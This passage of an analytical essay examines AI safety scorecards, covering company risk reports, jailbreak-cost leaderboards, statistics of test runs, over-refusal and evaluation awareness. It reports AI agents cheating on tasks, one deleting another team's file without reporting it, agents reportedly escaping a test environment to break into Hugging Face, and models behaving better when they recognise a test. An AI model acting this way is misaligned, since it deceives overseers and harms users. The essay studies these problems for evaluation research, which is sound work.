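A long report may also fail to support its conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. A scorecard that checks only whether a company has published a risk report would still give Anthropic full credit.

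Some information may be dangerous to publish. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. If so, a scorecard that rewarded Anthropic for publishing everything could make the race between companies worse. But a company could also use this reason as an excuse to hide something embarrassing.

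The two organisations' agreement partly dealt with this problem. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers who trusted METR could learn this without seeing the data behind it.

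Even if AI companies disclosed everything, graders would still face the harder problem of deciding what counts as good evidence about risk. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standard claims about risk that outsiders can check, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. An auditor can check a coal bill because everyone agrees what it should contain, but there is no such agreement about an AI company's risk report.

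### Weaker promises to pause

Several companies had promised to pause development or deployment if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards to handle. The summer 2026 Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic removed its commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its framework. The company now says only that it would consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

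One of the Index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in winter to B- in summer. Reviewers considered the framework the most detailed and praised its provisions for outside review. These may well be real improvements, but a reader who saw only the grade would not know that Anthropic had dropped the promise the panel most wanted companies to keep.

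Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the new framework in October after criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises Amodei's defence as an appeal to the need for flexibility. Amodei also argued that a company at the frontier has far more influence on the rest of the industry. A company that pauses alone could lose that influence to less careful rivals, and the world might be no safer.

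The problem with this argument is that every company can use it. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all judge some risks or safeguards by comparing them with what others do. If one of them lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their own rules. Anthropic did publish detailed reasons for its change, while the study found no clear justification for the earlier changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

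Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing together. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. This would avoid the problem of pausing alone, but neither company has said what would trigger a joint pause.

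### The graders' views on catastrophic risk

Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe could object that the AI Safety Index has its conclusion built in. One-sixth of the score depends on existential safety, which the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address. Another indicator measures whether a company has endorsed the Future of Life Institute's own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. Some of the reviewers are prominent campaigners on the subject. David Krueger, for example, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and the institute's website quotes him calling the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

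The institute replies that leading AI researchers regard planning for existential risk as urgent. It says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that the panel includes specialists in technical safety and governance. But it accepts that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". This is a reasonable defence of including existential risk planning in the scorecard, but readers still cannot tell how much the reviewers' views affect the grades.

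The published scores allow a partial check of how existential safety affects the grades. If the institute removed that domain and averaged the other five, Anthropic's score would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, a B- instead of a C+. OpenAI's would rise from 2.28 to about 2.4, which would restore its C+. Including existential safety lowers scores across the industry but barely changes the order of the nine companies. Without it, only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might change places.

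This is not conclusive, because reviewers who worry about catastrophe may also grade the other domains more strictly. SaferAI's ratings also put Anthropic and OpenAI first, but they are only partly independent evidence because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own domain on safety frameworks.

### Whether grades have changed what companies do

The strongest evidence that a scorecard changed companies' behaviour comes from the 2024 Transparency Index. According to Wan and colleagues, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items, and every company that was also in the first edition published something new. Some set up internal processes for preparing their reports. The researchers can be fairly confident that the Index prompted these disclosures because the companies made them in reports written for it.

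Some of these gains did not last. AI21 Labs earned about half of its 2024 points from new disclosures, but the following year it stopped disclosing its computing power and energy use.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index may have encouraged companies to publish their whistleblower policies, since the institute asked each company 16 questions about whistleblowing. In the winter edition, the institute credited Anthropic with sharing details of its policy and promising to publish it soon. By summer, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies with a public policy. However, companies were also preparing for new AI laws at the time.

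A whistleblower policy also takes fairly little effort to publish. The institute's website presents its recommendations to each company as ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". The summer reviewers found that a good policy did not guarantee good treatment. They thought Meta's policy was reasonable, but criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from disparaging it.

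Anthropic has also revised documents while METR was reviewing them. METR (2026) reviewed a report dated 11 February on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models, and then a new version it received on 3 March. It also published an original and an updated review of the February report on automated research, and expected Anthropic to change the public version. The timing suggests that detailed criticism from someone with private access can get a company to correct a report within weeks. But METR does not give grades, and a company can improve a report without making its practices safer.

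None of these cases shows that a company changed how it trains, tests or secures a model because of a grade, although a company could easily have done so without outsiders knowing the reason. Carmakers, by contrast, rebuilt the front of 97 vehicles within four years of the first small overlap crash tests. No comparable response to the AI scorecards is visible, perhaps partly because a poor grade does an AI company little harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

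## Scorecards that test AI models

Testers who give several AI models the same tasks can compare the models without relying on what companies disclose. Their results show large differences between the best and worst models. Smaller differences often mean little, because most tests include too few runs to tell the leading models apart. A model can also score well by refusing too many requests or by not being capable enough to do harm.

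### What each scorecard measures

Developers build safeguards to stop their models from giving dangerous help, and a jailbreak is any technique that gets past those safeguards. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI published a ranking of four models by how much it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as reliable if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking.

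| Model | Estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

A price in dollars is easier to interpret than a letter grade, but it could fall as the testers' tools improve, even if the model stays the same. The $14,000 figure is only a lower limit, so the leaderboard does not show which of the top two models is harder to break. FAR.AI also assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many reliable jailbreaks.

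A car with a good crash rating protects the people in it, but a model with a good safeguard score does much less to protect the public if another capable model is easy to break. FAR.AI points out that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker can try another. For this kind of harm, the lowest score matters more than the highest. FAR.AI therefore also published a minimum standard containing only defences that some developers already use.

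Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a broader scorecard, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the questions private to keep them out of training data. The most widely reported benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

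GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of 20 models, at 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Cawley (2026) reports the main argument for testing such ordinary tasks in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports this argument. InternetUA describes Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a security test.

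MLCommons, a non-profit that grew out of a group measuring the speed of AI hardware, runs a benchmark for chatbots called AILuminate. Engineers from competing companies helped build it, as with SPEC's computer benchmarks. It sends each system hidden requests in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). A group of AI models judges the answers, and the system receives one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent". Each test consists of one request and one answer, so the benchmark cannot detect harm that develops over a long conversation.

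The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced its Risk Index in *AI Safety Newsletter #66* in late 2025. The index averages a model's scores on six tests, which cover dangerous biology questions, jailbreaks, overconfidence, lying under pressure, strategic deception and harmful acts in text-based games. Lower scores are safer. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro, which led the Center's rankings of ability, came ninth.

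An average like this can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one model scores 10 on five tests and 90 on dangerous biology, while another scores 25 on all six. The first model averages 23.3, so it ranks as safer, even though it is much more willing to help with biology that could kill many people.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. The Claude models did best at following a developer's instructions when users tried to override them, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini generally resisted jailbreaks better. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly in Anthropic's tests, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often.

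OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results as an exact comparison. It knew its own models better, and its staff had found some of the test conversations by attacking those models, which could make them look worse than Anthropic's. Companies may not repeat the exercise often. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* quotes Anthropic as expecting such joint work to be a "small part" of its safety testing.

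### How many runs a ranking needs

GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% looks much better than the 4.1% of Claude Fable 5.2, but a few lucky runs could produce a difference of that size. Statisticians usually want 95% confidence, which means only a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models. They also want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true cheating rates, each model needs about this many independent runs:

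runs = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.85 comes from the chosen levels of confidence and power. For rates of 0.8% and 4.1%, the formula gives about 340 runs per model. Other pairs from Gray Swan's results need very different numbers:

| Models compared | Cheating rates | Independent runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 | 4.1% and 50.9% | About 10 |
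| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8% and 4.1% | About 340 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | About 580 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | About 16,400 |

A small test can therefore separate the best models from the worst, but ranking the two OpenAI models correctly requires an enormous one.

Faisal reports that Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios and runs each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would mean the agent cheated once. But 125 runs could not produce rates of 1.1% or 4.1%, so some scenarios probably have several variants.

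Repeating a scenario adds less information than running a new one, because a model that fails a scenario once will probably fail it again. Suppose the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3. With five runs per scenario, the testers need 2.2 times as many runs (1 + 4 × 0.3) as they would if the runs were independent, or about 750 runs spread over 150 scenarios. Repeating the same 25 scenarios would never provide more information than about 83 independent runs (25 ÷ 0.3).

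This calculation applies to readers who want to know how a model behaves on similar tasks in general. If they care only about those 25 scenarios, repeating them is enough. Giving every model the same scenarios also makes comparisons somewhat more precise, since a scenario that leads one model to misbehave may do the same to others.

Gray Swan's public competitions provide far more data. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

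But only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. So either most people made few attempts or success depended heavily on skill. A company therefore can't use an average rate per attempt to judge how well its model would hold up against an expert.

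### Mistakes by the judge

More runs do not correct a judge's errors. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that testers usually detect cheating by having people or AI models read the records, and that both can be unreliable. If a judge flags 1% of honest runs as cheating, a model that never cheats will score 1%, worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's published score. Efroni builds known opportunities to cheat into each task so that a program can check whether the agent used them.

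A judge can also miss cheating. In a study of cheating by agents, the American standards agency NIST had people confirm every case it reported, but warned that it might have missed others. It said its figures were not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

Grading errors affect a ranking most when the grader treats some models' answers differently from others'. In one prompt from OpenAI's test, a landlord who despised families and disabled people wanted a polite excuse to turn them away. Claude Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Claude Opus 4 explained how to choose tenants lawfully, and the automatic grader marked this as a failure. OpenAI found such errors for every model, but more often for the two Claude models. After OpenAI accounted for these errors, the Claude models did about as well as o3 on one jailbreak test.

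AILuminate's judge is deliberately strict and often marks safe answers as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues found that the error could span more than one grade. Grading each system relative to a reference system removes much of this error, because the judge is also too strict with the reference. Relative grading doesn't help a system whose answers the judge misclassifies unusually often because of their style.

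### The choice of denominator

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate". The rate is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it did not know. Because this leaves out the questions the model answered correctly, a model that gives fewer wrong answers than another can still look worse.

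Suppose two models each face 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong guesses | 12 | 15 |
| Questions declined | 8 | 45 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% (12 ÷ 20) | 25% (15 ÷ 60) |
| Share of all questions with a wrong answer | 12% | 15% |
| Share of the model's answers that are wrong | 13% (12 ÷ 92) | 27% (15 ÷ 55) |

Model B has a much lower hallucination rate but gives more wrong answers, and someone who receives an answer from it is about twice as likely to be misled. The hallucination rate is still useful because it measures how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but a doctor choosing a model would also want to know how many of its answers are wrong.

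OpenAI saw a similar trade-off when it asked models for facts about real people without letting them search the web. The Claude models gave very few wrong answers, but across OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more wrong ones. The Claude models would therefore rank above o3 if the models were scored on wrong answers, but below it if they were scored on correct ones.

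The same problem could affect cheating rates. A model that can do 90% of the tasks honestly and cheats on half of the rest would have a cheating rate of 5%. A model that can do only 40% honestly but cheats on a fifth of the rest would have a rate of 12%. The second model is less likely to cheat when stuck, but it gets stuck much more often. A company choosing an agent for similar tasks would want the overall rate, while a researcher asking how the models would behave on much harder tasks would learn more from how often they cheated when stuck.

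### Safety scores that track ability

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose with their scores on tests of general ability. A test of common misconceptions, for example, partly measures how much a model knows. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a company could train a more capable model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety without having done any safety work.

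A safety benchmark that correlates with ability can still be useful, because greater ability can prevent some kinds of harm. But it adds little to an ordinary ranking of ability, and it gives companies no extra reason to work on safety problems that greater ability will not solve.

Later evidence suggests the problem varies widely between benchmarks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measured the models' general knowledge and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means two measures put the models in the same order, −1 means the reverse order and 0 means no relationship.

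General knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success at ordinary customer service tasks, but only +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. When Wang and colleagues added newer models, the correlation with jailbreak resistance rose to +0.34 and the one with avoiding blackmail and leaks changed to −0.16. Both changes could be due to chance, but general knowledge did not come close to determining the ranking on either measure.

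The choice of score can also change what a single benchmark appears to measure. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. Models' scores on a standard general-knowledge exam had a correlation of +0.71 with overall accuracy on unsafe and harmless records, but only +0.16 with the share of harmless records they identified correctly.

Low ability can also make a model look safe. Another of the four benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit for safety. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, getting only 4% of them right. Ghosh and colleagues found the same problem in a trial with images, in which some models seemed "safe by accident" because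 they had misunderstood the request. A more capable version of such a model might be more dangerous.

Wang and colleagues found that three of the benchmarks ranked the 18 models in different orders, which is reasonable because recognising danger, resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful tasks are different skills. No single score can therefore represent an agent's safety. The researchers also nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. With seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the relationship disappeared (+0.02).

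There is often a gap between what a benchmark measures and what people conclude from it. Wang and colleagues cite *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and repeatedly found differences between the behaviour they measured and the risks they were said to address.

### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every request would be useless, yet it would score perfectly on a test made up only of harmful requests. Such a test cannot measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests.

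R-Judge's main score, called F1, gives an example. About 52.7% of its records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of the unsafe records, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct. F1 combines these two figures:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

The program's score was higher than those of five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If the score were instead the average of the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe records, the program would get only 50%, the same as guessing at random.

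The harm from over-refusal depends on how rare dangerous requests are. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and a model wrongly refuses 2% of the others, it turns away about 20 harmless requests for every dangerous one it receives. That might be acceptable for questions about making viruses more infectious, but it would not be for questions about medicines, where people who get no answer may come to harm.

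One solution is to publish two numbers, as Scale AI does on its FORTRESS leaderboard, which ranks models by how often they produce harmful content and also shows how often they refuse harmless requests. A company can still improve its rank by making its model refuse more, but readers can see that it has done so. MLCommons instead forbids developers from using AILuminate's categories to tune a system to refuse questions about those topics. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban.

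### When models reach the top score

Safety tests can saturate quickly. In OpenAI's test of whether users could make a model reveal a secret password, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100%. When Wang and colleagues tried a single well-known jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request. When they averaged the results of three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score, so the test could distinguish between them again.

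A perfect score is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a model passes 300 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (3 ÷ 300, at 95% confidence). At that rate, a model that performed a million similar tasks a day would fail about 10,000 times a day.

Attackers can also adapt. In an exploratory study for AILuminate, the share of attacks that worked rose from 8% to 78% after fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement. Ghosh and colleagues therefore warn that a skilled attacker who adapted to one system would get many more unsafe answers than their benchmark does. Gray Swan uses its competitions to collect new attacks for its tests. This should delay saturation, but it makes old and new scores hard to compare, as with crash ratings.

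### The model and the product

People rarely use a model by itself. A chatbot comes with hidden instructions and often filters that check requests and answers, while an agent also has tools and software that help it plan. Testers can get different results depending on which of these they include.

In OpenAI's exchange with Anthropic, both companies relaxed some external safeguards to let the tests run, so the results describe the models better than the products. OpenAI also gave an example of how much a product's design can matter. It told models to act as mathematics tutors and not reveal the answers, then had simulated students try to persuade them to do so. GPT-4.1 did fairly badly when this instruction was in the system message, the only place available for it with the Claude models. When OpenAI also used a separate developer message, GPT-4.1's score rose to above 75% and o3's to above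 98%. OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison to treat the companies equally, but developers who use its models can include one.

Extra software can make a model more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a government assessment of models released up to October 2025, compared models using only basic software with the best agents other developers had built around them. In late 2024, the better software raised the average success rate on programming tasks by almost 40%. A test with basic software can therefore underestimate what a criminal could do with the same model.

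*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a FAR.AI article, argues that companies should test their models both before and after adding safeguards, and says that most report only one result. The test without safeguards shows how much harm is possible if they fail, and the test with safeguards shows how well they work. The test without safeguards matters more for models with published weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters.

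A company may advertise an AILuminate grade only if the system it sells has the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Results from old versions of the benchmark must carry a warning that they are obsolete. MLCommons has since drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much a system's safety score falls under attack. Two products with the same ordinary grade could differ greatly on this second measure.

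Even a correct result soon goes out of date. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, but by early December Gray Swan was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A buyer can't assume that a new version will resist attacks as well as the old one.

### Named and anonymous results

Governments have tested many of the same companies' models but have often published less about each one. The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 systems by the time of its trends report. It ran most tasks ten times per model and found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. But it mostly published combined results and said it did not aim to compare specific models or developers.

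The institute found, for example, that one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other, but it did not name them. Policymakers can see from this that much stronger safeguards are possible, but a hospital cannot use it to choose a model, and the developer of the weaker one loses no customers. The Manchester Steam Users' Association had a similar problem when it identified firms only by number. FAR.AI published its results with names, which put much more pressure on xAI and Google, although it is too early to tell whether either company has responded.

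Anonymity has advantages. Companies may give a government more access to unreleased models if they do not expect a public ranking, and criminals can use a published ranking to choose which model to try first. That risk is limited, though, because FAR.AI kept some of its attacks secret and a determined attacker could compare a few models without help.

The UK AI Security Institute has named some of the models it tested. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its tests of ability. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to break the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time. The gap between this rate and the 0.8% that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that OpenAI's models have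 improved, because the models, tasks and definitions of cheating were all different.

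## AI models that recognise a test

Published cheating and jailbreak rates come from tests, so they mislead readers if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it does in ordinary use. Leading models clearly have this ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, but how much it changes their behaviour is less certain and seems to vary widely between models.

### How researchers measure recognition

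The simplest method is to show a model the record of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

Each model's score was its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work.

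Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

Whether a model classes a task as a test depends heavily on the question it is asked. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of some software and office tasks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked about the tasks' origin. Using the same questions for every model could understate a model's score by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately.

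Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably gives an upper limit on how often it would recognise a test unprompted. But a model might answer dishonestly, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

A second method is to count how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it might be being tested. In 2024 Claude 3 Opus remarked that an odd sentence in a long document might be there "to test if I was paying attention". This count is a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, since it can recognise one without mentioning it.

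The third method is to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic used two tools to do this for its April 2026 system card (a published report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. One translates the activity into text, and the other searches it for a pattern associated with tests. The two agreed only weakly, so the results are rough estimates. Outsiders usually cannot use this method on the leading models because companies keep the weights private.

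### What laboratories and outside testers have found

Models can come to recognise tests more often during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of tests where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training.

Remarks like these have already led companies to withhold results. In October 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The company said it would not report the full results because the model had often recognised all three scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

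In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it recognised a test, mostly without saying so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The rate was about 0.3% in about 2,700 turns from the company's own everyday coding work. Some of this difference may come from the subject matter, because the tests often involved high stakes and the coding work usually did not.

In one test, a simulated credit union customer hinted at suicide while adding a beneficiary to an account. The model gently offered a crisis line and, in its written reasoning, treated the customer as a real person. But the tool that translates the model's internal activity described the conversation as an AI safety test. The model might well have given a real customer the same answer, but the transcript alone can't establish that.

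Later figures are much higher, but Anthropic measured them differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of test transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised the test and this appeared to influence one of its choices. The figures were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These are shares of whole transcripts, but the 7.6% for Mythos Preview is a share of single turns. If recognition appeared independently in 7.6% of turns, about 55% of ten-turn conversations would contain it at least once (1 − 0.924^10). The two figures therefore do not show that recognition became almost six times as common.

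Other companies' models show the same trend. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

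### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises every test but behaves the same everywhere gets an accurate score. The score is wrong only if recognition also changes what the model does:

measured rate = share recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised

Suppose a model cheats on 5% of tasks when it suspects a test and on 30% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 80% of test tasks but only 4% of real ones, it will cheat on 10% of tasks in the test and 29% in real use. A rival that cheats on 20% of tasks everywhere would rank below the first model in the test, although customers would be better off with it.

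Researchers can estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing that recognition inside the model. Anthropic recorded the internal activity of an early version of Mythos Preview on prompts about an agent that recognises a test, and on matched prompts about one that does not. It then subtracted the difference between the two from the model's activity while the model worked. It also subtracted unrelated patterns, to check whether any interference would make the model behave worse.

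Suppressing recognition moderately increased bad behaviour. Most of the increase came from the model helping users with harmful requests, while deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. In this case, recognition made the model look somewhat safer than it was but probably did not change its rank. The experiment may understate the effect, because the patterns could not be subtracted more strongly without garbling the model's answers.

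Other evidence also suggests the effect is often small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes "only modest behavioral effects" from recognising tests and reasoning about how graders would score its answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as they did otherwise. It also cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues of 25 models that had reason to behave differently under observation. Only five showed a gap of more than 1 percentage point in how often they complied with requests.

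A small experiment from November 2026 found a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | Cheating rate with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

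The older model cheated 1.7 times as often as the newer one without the sentence, and 7.6 times as often with it. A test that the newer model recognised would greatly exaggerate its improvement.

The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Few real tests are so easy to recognise. But the result shows that two versions of the same model can respond very differently to the same cue, so testers cannot correct every model's score by the same amount.

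For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic published how often recognising a test seemed to affect the model's choices, but little or no estimate of how much its behaviour changed or in which direction. The direction matters because a model that recognises a test may behave worse as well as better. Li and colleagues note that it may take a harmful action because it recognises a simulation in which nobody will get hurt. It could also deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, which would make it look safer than it is.

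### How this differs from a defeat device

A model that behaves better in tests resembles a Volkswagen diesel, whose software cut pollution when it recognised an emissions test. The cases differ in ways that affect how regulators could respond:

| Question | Defeat device in a car | AI model that behaves better in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends it? | Engineers or managers | Possibly nobody |
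| Can inspection find it? | Often, by reading the code | Only partly, with tools that can disagree |
| Can outsiders observe ordinary behaviour? | Yes, by measuring cars on the road | Rarely, because developers and their customers hold the records |
| Who is liable? | Usually the manufacturer | Often unclear |

Volkswagen's engineers had to choose the conditions that would switch the software to its road mode. An AI model rewarded for doing well in training exercises that look like tests may learn to behave differently in situations that resemble them, without the developer intending it. In a middle case, the developer did not intend the behaviour but knows about it and advertises the test score anyway.

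Inspecting the code worked well for cars because it contained speed and distance limits that researchers could compare with the official test. A model has no equivalent list of conditions. Researchers can find internal patterns associated with tests, but they cannot be sure they have found them all. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

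Independent engineers could expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating by driving its cars on the road with portable instruments. Anyone can buy access to an AI model, but a researcher who sends it invented requests is still running a test. To observe ordinary use, the researcher needs real users' conversations, which are usually private.

Liability would depend on how the law defined the offence. A rule based on purpose, like the London High Court's for cars, would probably not cover behaviour that nobody intended. Such behaviour would be covered if the rule were based on the difference between how a model behaves in tests and in normal use, but that rule might punish a developer that had looked for the problem and failed to find it. Even without a special rule, a developer that knowingly advertised a misleading score might be liable for deceiving its customers.

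### When a penalty reached a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for signs of misbehaviour. In October 2026 Google described what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good grade without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

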